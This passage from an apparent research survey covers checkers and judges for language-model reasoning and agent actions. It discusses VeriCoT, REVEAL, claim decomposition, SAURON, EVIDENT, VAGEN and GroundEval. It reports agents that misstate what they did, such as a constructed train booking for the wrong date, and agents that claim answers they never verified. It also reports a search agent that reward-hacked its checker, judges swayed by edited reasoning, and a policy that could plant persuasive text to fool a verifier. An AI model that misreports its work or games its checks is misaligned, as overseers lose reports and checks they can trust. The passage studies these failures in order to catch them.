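| Dataset | Solutions that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among all solutions | Solutions with right answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
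| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 44% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 74% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 84% |

On the logic puzzles, passing the check is good evidence of a right answer. On the biomedical questions it adds little, because only about 86 of the 340 solutions passed and a difference of three points could easily be chance. The tax-law result also depends on few passing solutions, about 56 of 367. On both the biomedical and tax-law questions, most solutions with right answers failed the check. Some of these may have deserved to fail because they reached the right answer through bad reasoning, but the study can't show how many because it measures only final answers.

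VeriCoT can also return its findings to the model, which then revises the solution. On the puzzles, revision raised the pass rate from 45.2% to 60.1%, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. In the other two subjects, the pass rate rose by 8 to 10 points and accuracy by about 1. The revisions made the reasoning easier to verify without making the answers much more accurate. The check was more useful for choosing training examples. After training on solutions that had passed, a small Qwen model answered 51.1% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen solutions. The gain on the biomedical questions was about one point.

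### What a solver's proof leaves unchecked

The main objection to this method is that the solver proves only that one formula follows from others, without checking the formulas against the original sentences. A language model wrote all the formulas and supplied the missing premises, and Feng, Weir and colleagues acknowledge that either the formulas or the premises can be wrong.

In their results, 6% of the solutions that passed in ProofWriter, 16% in BioASQ and 13% in SARA still had a wrong final answer. Unless the answer key was wrong, the translation or the premises of those solutions must have been wrong or incomplete. The true share of faulty passes could be higher, because some solutions with right answers may also have passed by mistake.

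A bad premise can make almost any step pass. If a solution claimed that Moby is a fish, a model trying to support the claim could offer the premise "all whales are fish", and the solver would confirm the inference. VeriCoT can therefore have another language model assess the premises. That model rejected 16% of the common-sense premises in tax law, 7% in biomedicine and about 10% in the puzzles. It also rejected between 4% and 13% of the premises that supposedly came from the supplied text. These rates reflect that model's judgments, so the method still needs a judge, but it gives the judge a short list of explicit statements to assess.

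Feng, Weir and colleagues give no comparable rate for mistranslation, but one of their own examples shows how it can happen. A puzzle solution reasons that since the tiger visits the mouse, and anything's visiting the mouse makes the mouse big, the mouse is big. With $V$ for "the tiger visits the mouse" and $B$ for "the mouse is big", the translation amounts to

$$\big(V\land(V\rightarrow B)\big)\rightarrow B$$

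This formula is true whatever the tiger does. The original sentence means that the mouse is big, while the formula means only that it would be big if the two conditions held. The step passed even though the preceding step, which was supposed to establish the tiger's visit, had failed. That earlier failure still made the whole solution fail, but this step would also have passed if no earlier step had mentioned the visit.

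This kind of mistranslation is easier to correct than a learned checker's mistake, because anyone who reads the formula can see the error. When a process reward model wrongly scores a step at 0.9, there is nothing comparable to inspect. A judge model can write an analysis that people can inspect, but that analysis may not be the reason for its ruling.

### Running code

A judge that can run code doesn't have to rely on its own arithmetic. Code can settle whether 12 × 3 is 38, whether a number satisfies an equation, or whether a program passes a given test. It can also refute a general claim by finding a counterexample, though failing to find one proves little. For example, $n^2+n+41$ is prime for every whole number $n$ from 0 to 39, so a program that tested only those values would find no counterexample to the claim that it is always prime. But at $n=40$ it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

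Running the code can help a lot when good tests exist. In Jin and Chen's study of code review, it more than halved the share of correct MBPP programs that GPT-4o rejected.

Developers can also train a judge to decide when to run code. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a judge that writes code during its evaluation, reads the output and continues reasoning. It receives the full reward only if its verdict matches the reference label, its output has the required format, and its code runs without errors in at most three calls. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, where there is usually nothing to compute, it must also avoid running code to earn the format reward. Training excludes the code's output from the text the judge learns to produce, so that the judge doesn't memorise results instead of computing them.

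This reward checks that the code runs, not that it computes the right thing. Suppose a response claims that an £80 coat reduced by 20% and then by a further 10% costs £56. A judge that adds the two discounts and runs `80 * 0.7` will get 56 and confirm the claim. The second discount applies to the reduced price, so the right calculation is `80 * 0.8 * 0.9`, which gives £57.60. Both lines run without errors, so either would earn full credit if the judge reached the right verdict for some other reason.

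## Checking claims against documents

A checker needs a document, not a calculation, to establish when the Eiffel Tower opened. It has to find the right document and decide what that document proves. Researchers usually divide this work into five stages, and a mistake at any stage can lead the checker to reject a true claim or accept a false one.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a judge writes, "It opened in 1889, two years later than B says." A checker first splits the sentence into atomic claims: it opened in 1889, and B gives a date two years earlier. Only the first needs an outside document. The checker replaces "it" with "the Eiffel Tower" so that the claim makes sense on its own, then searches for relevant passages. It decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. Finally, it combines the results for all the claims into one result for the whole text.

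Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove the part that is false. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 because New York unveiled the Statue of Liberty in 1886" contains two correct dates, and a checker that looks up only the dates will miss the false "because". A checker can also miss a false assumption. *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) gives the example "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". A checker might look for a Bollywood winner that year without checking whether any Oscars were awarded, and the first ceremony was in 1929.

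Serious splitting mistakes may be uncommon. Researchers examined 120 text segments by hand for *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks answers to veterinary questions, and found problems in 11. Most were slight changes of meaning or incomplete splits, and correcting them changed the average score over the whole sample by only 0.006. A splitter must also leave out text that makes no factual claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypotheticals as claims can penalise a model unfairly.

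Lost context can turn a true claim into a false one. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim about John Smith's position on government regulations that omits which regulations the original sentence was about. A fact-checker might then find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false, even though that doesn't contradict the original sentence.

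In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a claim into parts improved accuracy significantly when each part came with its own passages. When every part came with the same passages, gathered for the claim as a whole, splitting did not help and often made the results worse.

A checker can judge a claim to be fully supported when the evidence supports only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that this error recurs with claims that have several parts. To prevent this error, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its judge to answer "supported" only if the passages establish the whole claim.

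Combining the rulings can hide an important failure. A rationale with support for nine of its ten claims averages 90%, even if the unsupported claim decided the verdict. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which checks clinical sentences against quoted guidelines, uses a stricter rule within each sentence. If the quotation contradicts one point, the whole sentence counts as contradicted, even if the quotation supports the rest.

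### REVEAL

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, an early dataset for testing how well checkers assess reasoning that mixes facts with inferences. It contains step-by-step answers from three language models, including GPT-3. The questions range from sports to estimates such as how much water a school uses in a week. The main set has 1,002 answers, with 3,360 steps in total.

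Annotators first labelled whether each step was relevant to the question, and whether it stated a fact, drew an inference or both. For a factual step, they read up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and recorded whether these fully supported, partially supported, contradicted or did not support it. For an inference, they decided whether it followed from the earlier steps, assuming all the facts in those steps were true.

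Jacovi and colleagues collected five labels for each decision, mostly from a pool of 13 annotators, and split the factual and logical checks into separate tasks. Agreement between annotators was still modest, at 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They moved 224 answers with disputed steps into a separate set, so the main test leaves out the most ambiguous cases.

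The traces failed much more often on facts than on logic. 87.5% of the inferences were correct, but only 43.8% of the factual steps had full support. The checkers were mostly worse at checking inferences than at checking facts. Their scores here are F1 scores averaged over the possible labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Checker | Supported or not | Supported, contradicted or open | Inference correct or not |
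|---|---|---|---|
| T5 classifier (11 billion parameters) | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |

The T5 classifier, trained to tell whether one text implies another, was best at recognising when a document supports a claim. Its score fell by 33 points when it also had to distinguish a contradiction from a lack of evidence, probably because it outputs only a single number for support. It also did badly on inferences. The prompted models tended to accept bad inferences.

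Checking each step separately worked better than judging the whole trace. PaLM-2-L scored 61.9 when Jacovi and colleagues asked it for one ruling on a whole trace, and 76.4 when they combined its rulings on the individual steps. GPT-3 improved from 35.6 to 71.9 with the same change.

The annotators found no support for 38.6% of the factual steps. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 of these and found that 19 were false and 21 were true. For 13 of the true steps, the retrieved passages were relevant, but the reader needed further knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. For six, the search returned irrelevant passages. Another step made two claims, and the passages supported only one. The last step mentioned "Brown" without making clear that this was the basketball player Jaylen Brown, so the search found nothing useful.

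These cases are hard to interpret because the models answered from memory and the researchers searched for evidence afterwards. *GRACE* (2026), a later benchmark, gives the model all the documents before it answers, so an unsupported step comes from the model rather than from a failed search. This design does not test the search, however. *GRACE* also records the type of error, which REVEAL does not.

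### When agreement with a source is not enough

In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to assess agreement with the documents separately from truth. They use "faithfulness" for what is called grounding here. Their opening example asks when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The supplied document correctly gives 1949 as the year of publication, and the answer states that Orwell wrote the novel in 1949, but he had written it by 1948.

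The document is accurate, but the answer misuses it. Ma and colleagues worry that a judge trained only on the label "incorrect" might wrongly learn to treat the document as unreliable. A strict grounding check would catch the error here, because a publication date doesn't establish when someone wrote a book. But the check would only show that the claim is unsupported. To call the claim false, the judge needs information that the document leaves out.

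Their other examples cover each combination of the two rulings:

| Agrees with the documents | Correct | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The strongest vodka is 96% alcohol, as the document states |
| Yes | No | A seller who fails to deliver owes three to ten times the price under the E-Commerce Law; the document misstates the law |
| No | Yes | 100 grams of ham sausage has about 212 kilocalories; no document gives the figure |
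| No | No | Sketching a cube teaches students to combine square and round forms |

The Thinking-supervised Reward Model (TRM) checks an answer one sentence at a time. It judges whether the sentence agrees with the documents, writes a short reason, and then judges whether the sentence is correct. Ma and colleagues trained it on 93,322 sentences from answers to questions from Tencent's search engine, 13% of which were incorrect. One annotator labelled whether each sentence agreed with the documents. A second, who saw that label and could consult the web and reference works, labelled whether the sentence was correct and explained the decision.

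The model first learned to imitate these labels and explanations. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, its reward for each sentence was

$$r=c+0.5f$$

where $c$ scores the ruling on correctness and $f$ the ruling on agreement. It also earned a bonus for catching an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one. The bonus mattered because so few sentences were incorrect. Without it, reinforcement learning made the model worse at finding them. The reward still ignored the written reason, so this stage improved on outcome-only training by checking an intermediate ruling without checking the argument that connects it to the final one.

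TRM did slightly better than a judge trained only on whether each sentence was correct. Its F1 score for finding incorrect sentences was 0.345, compared with 0.319 for the other judge. Flagging every sentence as incorrect would have scored about 0.22. TRM picked out the worst of several answers to a question 36.9% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the other judge, a difference of at most five of the 214 test questions.

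TRM also has to make its second ruling without the annotators' sources. Its reason for accepting the calorie figure is that it "aligns with common knowledge", which a reader can't check. When the documents are wrong or incomplete, the ruling depends on what the model learned in training, which may include the same mistake.

Ma and colleagues then used TRM as a reward for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Since a very short answer can be correct without being useful, they combined TRM with a second reward for answers that a preference model scored highly. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to 94 difficult Tencent questions and 100 questions from CRUD, a public dataset.

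| Reward | Fully correct answers, Tencent (of 94) | Fully correct answers, CRUD (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48 | 66 |
| Preference only | 53 | 76 |
| TRM only | 50 | 84 |
| Both | 59 | 86 |

Adding TRM to the preference reward raised the number of fully correct answers by six on one test and ten on the other. Ma and colleagues did not train a policy with the simpler correctness judge, so the gain may come from having any reward for correctness, even one that doesn't first check agreement with the documents.

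### Small verifiers with and without reasoning

Checking every claim with a large model is expensive, so researchers also train small ones. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained two versions of a one-billion-parameter Gemma model to decide whether a document supports a claim. Both learned from the same 24,100 examples, but one wrote a short rationale before its verdict and the other gave only the verdict. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right verdict.

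The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a model accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50. On LLMAggreFact, which combines nine sets of claims, the version with reasoning scored 78.1 and the version without scored 57.5. MiniCheck, a verifier with seven billion parameters, scored 77.4.

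This comparison is well controlled, but it doesn't show that small verifiers need to write out their reasoning. AlignScore, which is about a third of the size and only returns a score, reached 70.4 on the same test, so the version without reasoning seems to have learned its task unusually badly. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, that version scored 21.7, while a model that had learned nothing should score about 50. Something else probably went wrong, such as reversed labels or answers in the wrong format, so the 43-point gap on SciFact is poor evidence for the value of reasoning.

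How the model learned to reason also mattered. Asking the original Gemma model to think step by step lowered its score from 55.7 to 51.4. Rao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for the right format and a correct verdict. Even when they started with a model already trained on the written rationales, the resulting model scored only 74.2. It had started to accept claims that reused the document's wording, without checking whether the document supported them. The training run was short, and a longer one or a different reward might have worked better.

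Accuracy was highest for medium-length rationales. Models tended to accept too many claims when their rationales were shortest and reject too many when they were longest. Length may not be the cause, since hard cases may lead to longer rationales. *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* reports that giving a model explicit strategies for true-or-false questions cut the text it generated by over 80% compared with letting it reason freely, while its accuracy stayed competitive.

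The small verifier was also close to guessing when a claim required arithmetic on figures in the document, with an accuracy of 52.2%. Extra training that included such claims raised this to 61.0%, but running code would check them more reliably.

### Rewarding a search agent for using its evidence

A search agent looks up its own documents. It writes a thought, sends a query, reads the passages that come back, and repeats this until it answers. Xu, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, examined in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) whether agents trained only on final answers use what they find. They measured whether each query follows from the thought before it, whether each thought uses the passages just retrieved, and whether the last thought supports the answer.

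The agents were worst at using the passages. One agent, Search-R1, had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. Its search returned a biography of the banker Walter Sachs, which names his parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The agent wrote that there was no information about her husband and eventually answered "partner", which was her son's position at Goldman Sachs.

Accuracy scores did not reveal this weakness. Two versions of Search-R1 answered 43.1% and 43.6% of questions correctly, averaged over seven datasets, but the first used the retrieved passages in 61% of the cases checked and the second in only 36%. The second had received an extra reward for following the required format, and it often issued its next query without discussing what it had found.

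Xu and colleagues retrained Search-R1 with a small additional reward for thoughts that used the passages. A correct answer was worth 1 and the new reward had a weight of 0.05. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too slow and expensive to check every thought during training, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on its judgments to do this instead. The Qwen model's judgments matched one researcher's on 91 of 100 examples.

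Average accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and the use of passages from 61% to 70%. When the researchers applied the new reward from the start, the use of passages reached 77% but accuracy was only 43.3%. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent learned to satisfy the checker at the expense of the task. They therefore trained on answers alone for the first pass through the data and then phased in the new reward.

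The improvement in accuracy is small, but three training runs gave similar results. The improvement in the use of passages is less certain because the same checker supplied the reward and measured the outcome. Under its instructions, the checker judges only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, so it could pass a thought that discusses a passage but misreads it.

### Missing, outdated and conflicting sources

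A failed search is some evidence against a claim, but how much depends on the search. Let $t$ be the share of claims that are true and $m$ the chance that the search finds no support for a true one. If it never finds support for a false claim, then

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{no support})=\frac{tm}{tm+(1-t)}$$

If 90% of claims are true and the search fails to find support for 30% of those, an unsupported claim still has a 73% chance of being true. If the search fails for only 5%, the chance is 31%. About half the unsupported steps that Jacovi and colleagues examined in REVEAL were true, so a judge that treated every unsupported step as false would wrongly reject about a fifth of all the factual steps in the dataset.

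Using such a judge as a reward would discourage true statements. Suppose a supported claim earns 1 point, an unsupported one loses 1, and the search finds support for 40% of true claims. A claim with a 90% chance of being true then has an expected reward of $0.36-0.64=-0.28$, so the policy would learn to leave it out and write only what the search can easily confirm.

Giving open claims a score of 0 removes that penalty, but it also lets the policy add claims that nobody can check without lowering its score. The checker needs separate labels to distinguish open claims from contradicted ones. *SAGE* (2026), a system for reading ancient Chinese documents, uses "supported", "contradicted", "insufficient" and "not applicable". ThinknCheck instead puts contradicted and unsupported claims in one category, which is enough to decide whether a document supports a claim but not whether the claim is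 false. A judge without a search tool can also make the distinction. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) instructs its judge to list the claims it cannot verify and not to assume that they are either true or false.

Even a contradiction doesn't disprove a claim if the source is out of date. Xu and colleagues' agents searched a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, in which Elizabeth II is still the British monarch. If a policy correctly wrote that she had died, a checker using that copy would find a contradiction. The checker has to compare the date of the source with the time the claim is about. Asking for a second ruling from memory, as TRM does, helps only if the model's memory is more recent than the document.

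When sources disagree, counting them can mislead because some may be copies of others. In the search for Louisa Goldman's husband, two of the three passages were identical. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tells its judge to cite both sides of a conflict and not to let repeated or copied passages outweigh the rest. *AutoVerifier* (2026) gives more weight to documents whose own evidence supports more of their claims. This method lowers the weight of a document that overstates its results, but a document built consistently on false data would still get a high weight.

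## Checking an agent's account against its actions and their results

An agent here is a language model that carries out a task with tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a spreadsheet, and then reports what it did. It can write "The booking is complete" whether or not that is true, and no reference work can show whether it booked the right train.

The claim can be checked against tool outputs, which are what a website, program or search returned to the agent. It can also be checked against screenshots of the agent's screen, the files it produced, and the final state, which is what accounts, databases and settings contain after the agent has stopped. The software that runs the agent records the agent's actions and the responses to them in the execution trace, while the agent itself writes the solution trace.

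Evidence written by the agent itself can mislead a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (January 2026) found that changing only an agent's written reasoning can substantially increase how often judges accept failed tasks. Plausible solution traces similarly sway many judges in question answering.

### A booking for the wrong date

In this constructed example, a user asks an agent to book two seats on a train from Leeds to York on 12 June. The agent clicks 12 June on the website's calendar, then changes the number of passengers from one to two, which reloads the page and resets the date to 11 June. The agent doesn't notice, pays, and reports that the right date is selected and both seats are booked.

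| Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The agent's final message | The right date is selected |
| Record of the agent's clicks | The agent clicked 12 June |
| Screenshot from just after that click | 12 June highlighted on the calendar |
| Final confirmation page | Two seats from Leeds to York on 11 June |

A judge that reads only the agent's final message has no reason to doubt it. The clicks and the earlier screenshot could make the judge more confident, because both seem to confirm the date. They accurately show what happened before the page reloaded, but only the final page shows whether the agent booked the date it claimed. That page also confirms that the agent booked both seats, as it said.

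The final page isn't enough to check every instruction. For example, if the user had also asked the agent to read the refund terms before paying, the page would look the same whether or not the agent had read them. A judge would need the execution trace to check that.

### How SAURON checks a claim before using it

In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built a verifier called SAURON that can search both the final state and the execution trace of an agent's run. It marks the run as meeting or failing each criterion on a list, such as "The saved Amazon total matches the retrieved account data".

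A small model first groups criteria that are likely to need the same evidence and writes a short summary of the run. Another model, the investigator, then works through each group. It can use the summary to decide where to look, but not as evidence. Because the run can be very long, the investigator sends queries that return small parts of it instead of receiving it all.

When the investigator finds something useful, it submits a claim with its type and the exact location of the evidence in the trace or the final state. SAURON fetches the content at that location. If the claim is exact, such as the value of a stored number, ordinary code can compare it with the content. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model call decides whether the content fully supports it. That call includes only the claim and the content, so the investigator's other arguments can't influence the decision.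 SAURON returns any rejected claim with a reason, and the investigator can revise it.

The investigator then proposes a verdict on each criterion. SAURON accepts the verdict only if it cites verified claims that are relevant and sufficient. If a criterion covers a whole set, for example by using the word "every", and belongs to a large group, another model call checks that the claims cover all of the set. Each verdict comes with a list of evidence that a person can inspect.

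In the booking example, the investigator could submit the claim that the confirmed booking is for 11 June and cite the final page as evidence. The claim would pass and support a verdict that the date requirement was unmet. A claim that the booking is for 12 June would fail against the same page, regardless of what the agent had written.

The investigator reads the criteria from the start to know what to look for, but the verdict has to wait for verified claims. SAURON can therefore reject a false claim, but it is less protected against an investigator that submits only the true claims that favour one verdict.

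### SAURON's accuracy and cost

The main test used 100 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a personal assistant, handling requests such as "audit my subscriptions". The median run had 20 tool calls. Human annotators labelled 2,586 criteria and marked about 30% of them as unmet. The table compares five verifiers, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The F1 score measures how well each verifier found the unmet criteria.

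| Verifier | Evidence it can inspect besides the agent's final response | F1 | Disagreements with human labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Final state and trace | 0.96 | 65 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 121 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes to the state | 0.92 | 124 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 688 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trace | 0.52 | 1,204 | $235 |

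SAURON cost about $3 per run, or 12 cents per criterion. Its disagreement rate of 2.5% is probably close to the limit of what the labels can measure, since the two annotators disagreed on 5% of the criteria before a senior colleague settled the differences. Agent-as-a-Judge also had access to the trace, but it made more mistakes than it would have by marking every criterion as met. It was designed for code-generation tasks, which may partly explain its mistakes.

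SAURON also had the highest F1 with each of the seven other models that Sanayei and colleagues tried, although its lead over Gandalf shrank to 0.01 with Claude Sonnet 5. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, SAURON scored 0.91 for $7.80. Gandalf with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.01 higher but cost 50 times as much.

Gandalf couldn't see the trace in this test, so the comparison doesn't show how much SAURON gains from checking claims. A second test gave some competing methods the full trace. It used 637 pairs of runs, with a fault inserted in one run of each pair. The faults included deleting a tool call, adding an email the user never asked for, and changing a stored value. SAURON judged 97% of the faulty runs correctly and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. With the full trace, the figures were 84% and 13% for Autorubric, and 74% and 7% for Gandalf.

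SAURON did worst on faults in the order of events, where Autorubric with the full trace made no mistakes. The test may also favour SAURON somewhat, because SAURON is instructed to look for conflicts between the trace and the final state, and some of the faults are such conflicts.

Turning off SAURON's claim checks, so that it accepted every claim whose source existed, lowered its F1 by 0.03 and its cost by 40% on a mixed set of 860 decisions. Removing its access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. Seeing the right evidence therefore mattered more than checking claims about it. The set probably exaggerates the difference, because about 40% of the decisions came from the test with inserted faults, many of which only the trace could reveal.

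TRAIL is a set of 148 recorded runs in which annotators marked real errors. On the larger part of it, SAURON found 73% of the marked locations, compared with 55% for the best rival, but the full test cost $841, about twice as much as with either rival. Searching small parts of a run saves little when the task is to rule out errors anywhere in it. The location score doesn't penalise a verifier for pointing to places without errors.

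Sanayei and colleagues have not yet used SAURON as a training reward. Tests with inserted faults also can't show how well it would work against a policy that had learned to exploit it, for example by leaving persuasive text in a file that one of SAURON's model calls later reads.

### Correct answers that the agent never verified

Some agents give an answer that may well be good without looking at the evidence for it. In one test, a user with a background in finance wanted a beginner-friendly certificate in data analytics from Coursera. The agent waited on the home page, opened nothing, and recommended the Google Data Analytics certificate. It described the curriculum and the course's suitability for beginners in detail, although the home page showed little more than the course's name.

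*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens on 220 tasks written for real websites. For each task, people listed the facts an agent would have to see to answer reliably. A judge then extracts the text and visual details from the agent's screenshots, matches this evidence to the agent's claims and the required facts, and decides whether it explicitly supports them. When the judge extracted the evidence first, its rulings agreed with human ones 89% to 97% of the time, depending on the length of the run, compared with 58% to 72% when it worked directly from the images.

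An agent running on Gemini 3 Flash completed 83.2% of the tasks. In 48.6% of all tasks, it saw every required fact and its main claims had support. In another 21.8%, it saw the required facts but added claims that went beyond them, and in 12.7% it never saw all the required facts. Three annotators reviewed 27 runs from the last group and agreed unanimously that 25 lacked required evidence.

The stricter measure can also change which agent ranks higher. On the 70 English tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 80.0% and GPT-5.4 completed 70.0%, but GPT-5.4 had full support for its answers in 51.4% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for Claude. On the 150 Korean tasks, Claude completed 74.0% and GPT-5.4 completed 56.7%, but Claude was only slightly ahead on answers with full support, at 30.0% against 27.3%.

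An agent's correct but unverified answer is a form of spurious correctness. Whether to penalise it depends on the task. A price or a timetable can change after training, so an agent that relies on memory will eventually be wrong. Looking up stable facts again may only waste time, and Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can give too little credit for reasonable common sense.

Telling the Gemini agent not to use its own knowledge reduced its share of English tasks with full support from 55.7% to 48.6%. It also completed far fewer tasks, 71.4% instead of 87.1%. Full support was therefore slightly more common among the tasks it completed, but the agent did not become better at finding evidence.

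### Gaps in the record

A judge that relies on recordings can't recover what they leave out. In one of Nam and colleagues' examples, a product photo supports the agent's answer, but the judge's first step doesn't record the relevant details, so the later steps find no evidence for the claim. In the booking example, the final screenshot might show only "Booking confirmed", with the date out of view further down the page.

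Missing evidence also makes it hard to establish that something didn't happen. A search of the trace that finds no refund terms may have used the wrong words or covered only part of the run. SAURON therefore doesn't treat an empty search as proof that something is absent. It can check every recorded tool call for a particular tool, but this shows only that the agent didn't use that tool. When SAURON runs out of time or money before it can decide, it marks the criterion as unmet and labels the evidence as missing. If a training reward didn't take that label into account, it would penalize the agent for a gap in the log.

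Some records are only claims. SAURON once accepted a project milestone labelled "LLC filed" as support for a statement about a company's registration, but the human annotators considered the statement unsupported. The label did exist, so checking its location and wording couldn't reveal that it was only a claim.

### A verifier that can look for itself

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents VAGEN, which can fill some of these gaps for agents that operate computers and phones. Its verifier starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. Another model writes the summary and leaves out the agent's plans and analysis, which may be mistaken. If the screenshot and summary aren't enough, the verifier looks at earlier screenshots. As a last resort, it can act in the environment by running commands or code, or by using the same screen as the agent.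 In the booking example, it could scroll down the confirmation page or open the list of bookings.

Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 desktop tasks, with labels that people had partly corrected. It correctly judged 92.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs and 93.4% of UI-TARS's, a much weaker agent. The next best method, which also acts in the environment, reached 87.3% and 88.4%. VAGEN's lead was smaller on phone tasks, at just under two percentage points for each agent.

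VAGEN was more accurate on Claude's runs when it had tools for acting, but it took more steps. Measured against the benchmark's original labels, its accuracy was 83.1% with the tools and 78.5% without them, while the average number of steps per check was 17.4 and 6.4, respectively. Of the runs the verifier accepted, 6% of Claude's and 11.5% of UI-TARS's had failed.

VAGEN still worked as a training reward despite these errors. Training with its verdicts raised UI-TARS's success rate from 22.4% to 34.3%, compared with 30.5% for the next best method. The training used about 6,000 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 96,000 attempts to judge. If the runs were of similar length, judging that many with SAURON would cost about $290,000 using GPT-5.6 Sol, at $3 per run, and about $7,500 using GPT-5.6 Luna.

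A verifier that can act can also change what it is checking. If it opened the train booking and accidentally selected 12 June, the final page would match the agent's claim, so any later check would find nothing wrong. Even opening an email can change it by marking it as read. VAGEN can run with instructions not to alter evidence and a second model that screens its actions, but neither makes changes impossible. Accuracy was only slightly lower without these restrictions, which suggests that harmful changes were rare in the test environments. For real accounts, Cui and colleagues recommend limited permissions.

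SAURON reduces this risk by reading the final state without write access and running code on a copy of the files. But the copy contains only what was saved. Revisiting the real website can also mislead a verifier, because prices and availability may have changed since the agent's visit. EVIDENT's judge therefore uses only the screenshots from the original run.

### Fixed rules and their limits

A developer can avoid a judge's mistakes by replacing the judge with rules. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, scores a run by comparing the recorded events with a list of requirements. The requirements state what evidence the agent has to check, which records each person may open, and which dates are relevant. Software drafts the list from an example run and a person corrects it. The same record then always gets the same score:

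$$S=(w_aA+w_tT)(1-v)^2$$

Here $A$ is the score for the answer, $T$ is the score for the steps that led to it, and $v$ is the rate at which tool calls break the rules on access or dates. The weights $w_a$ and $w_t$ depend on the question. For questions about whether something is missing, $w_a$ is 0.3 and $w_t$ is 0.7, because a bare "no" is easy to guess.

One such question asked whether a page had been created on a company's internal website. The agent answered no, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the path 0.273, for a combined score of $0.7\times0.273=0.191$. Two AI judges scored the same response 0.85 and 0.9 without seeing the trace or the answer key. This shows the danger of judging an agent by its own account, but not that rules are better than a judge with access to the evidence.

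On a question about something missing, these weights could also give a wrong answer after a perfect search a higher score (0.7) than a correct answer without any search (0.3).

Flynt used GroundEval to test one agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions about an invented company. The agent's average combined score was 0.350. On questions about missing events, its answers scored 0.359 when it could search and 0.487 when it answered without any evidence, and the gap was larger on questions about cause and effect. The agent may have misread what it found, or the answer key may be wrong. No one compared GroundEval's scores with human judgements, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

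Rule-based checks can be consistently wrong. The desktop benchmark that Cui and colleagues used has a script to check whether the agent completed each task. Of roughly 159 Claude runs that the scripts marked as failures, two annotators agreed that 34 had succeeded. In one, the agent had to rename a photo after the mountain it showed, and the script rejected "Mount Huashan.jpg" because its list of accepted names contained only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg". In another, the agent changed a browser's language with a typed command instead of through the menus.

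A model can recognise answers that the author of a rule didn't foresee, but it can also read the rule too literally. Sanayei and colleagues examined SAURON's 65 disagreements with human labels and found that 48 arose because SAURON read the criterion more strictly. One criterion required a report to give the next billing date as May 22, 2026. SAURON rejected "next billing May 22" because it lacked the year, while the annotators accepted it. In 62 of the 65 cases, the dispute was about what the criterion meant, not what the evidence showed.

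For some requests, nobody can write a rule that identifies the right answer. One EVIDENT task is a request for compact furniture for occasional guests, and many products would do. People can still list what the agent has to check, such as whether the item can serve as a bed and suits a small room. When two annotators independently wrote such lists for 50 tasks, a third judged the lists equivalent for 48 of them. A judge can use the list to check whether the agent looked at a sofa bed's dimensions, even if people disagree about whether the bed is compact.

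## Training judges to match reference reasons

The checks described so far find mistakes after a judge or an agent has made them. Developers can also build a check into the training reward, so that a correct verdict with good reasons scores higher than a lucky one. The most direct way is to reward the judge for reasons that match the ones that people or a stronger model gave for the same verdict.

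### Paying for the human reasons

Wang and colleagues, who measured how many human reasons a judge recovers, turned a variant of that measure into a reward in a project called RationaleRM. During training, the judge lists as many reasons as it likes in order of importance, and a small Qwen model matches them with the experts' list. The list then earns its average precision:

$$R_{\text{rationale}}=\frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k}P@k\cdot\mathbb{I}(k)$$

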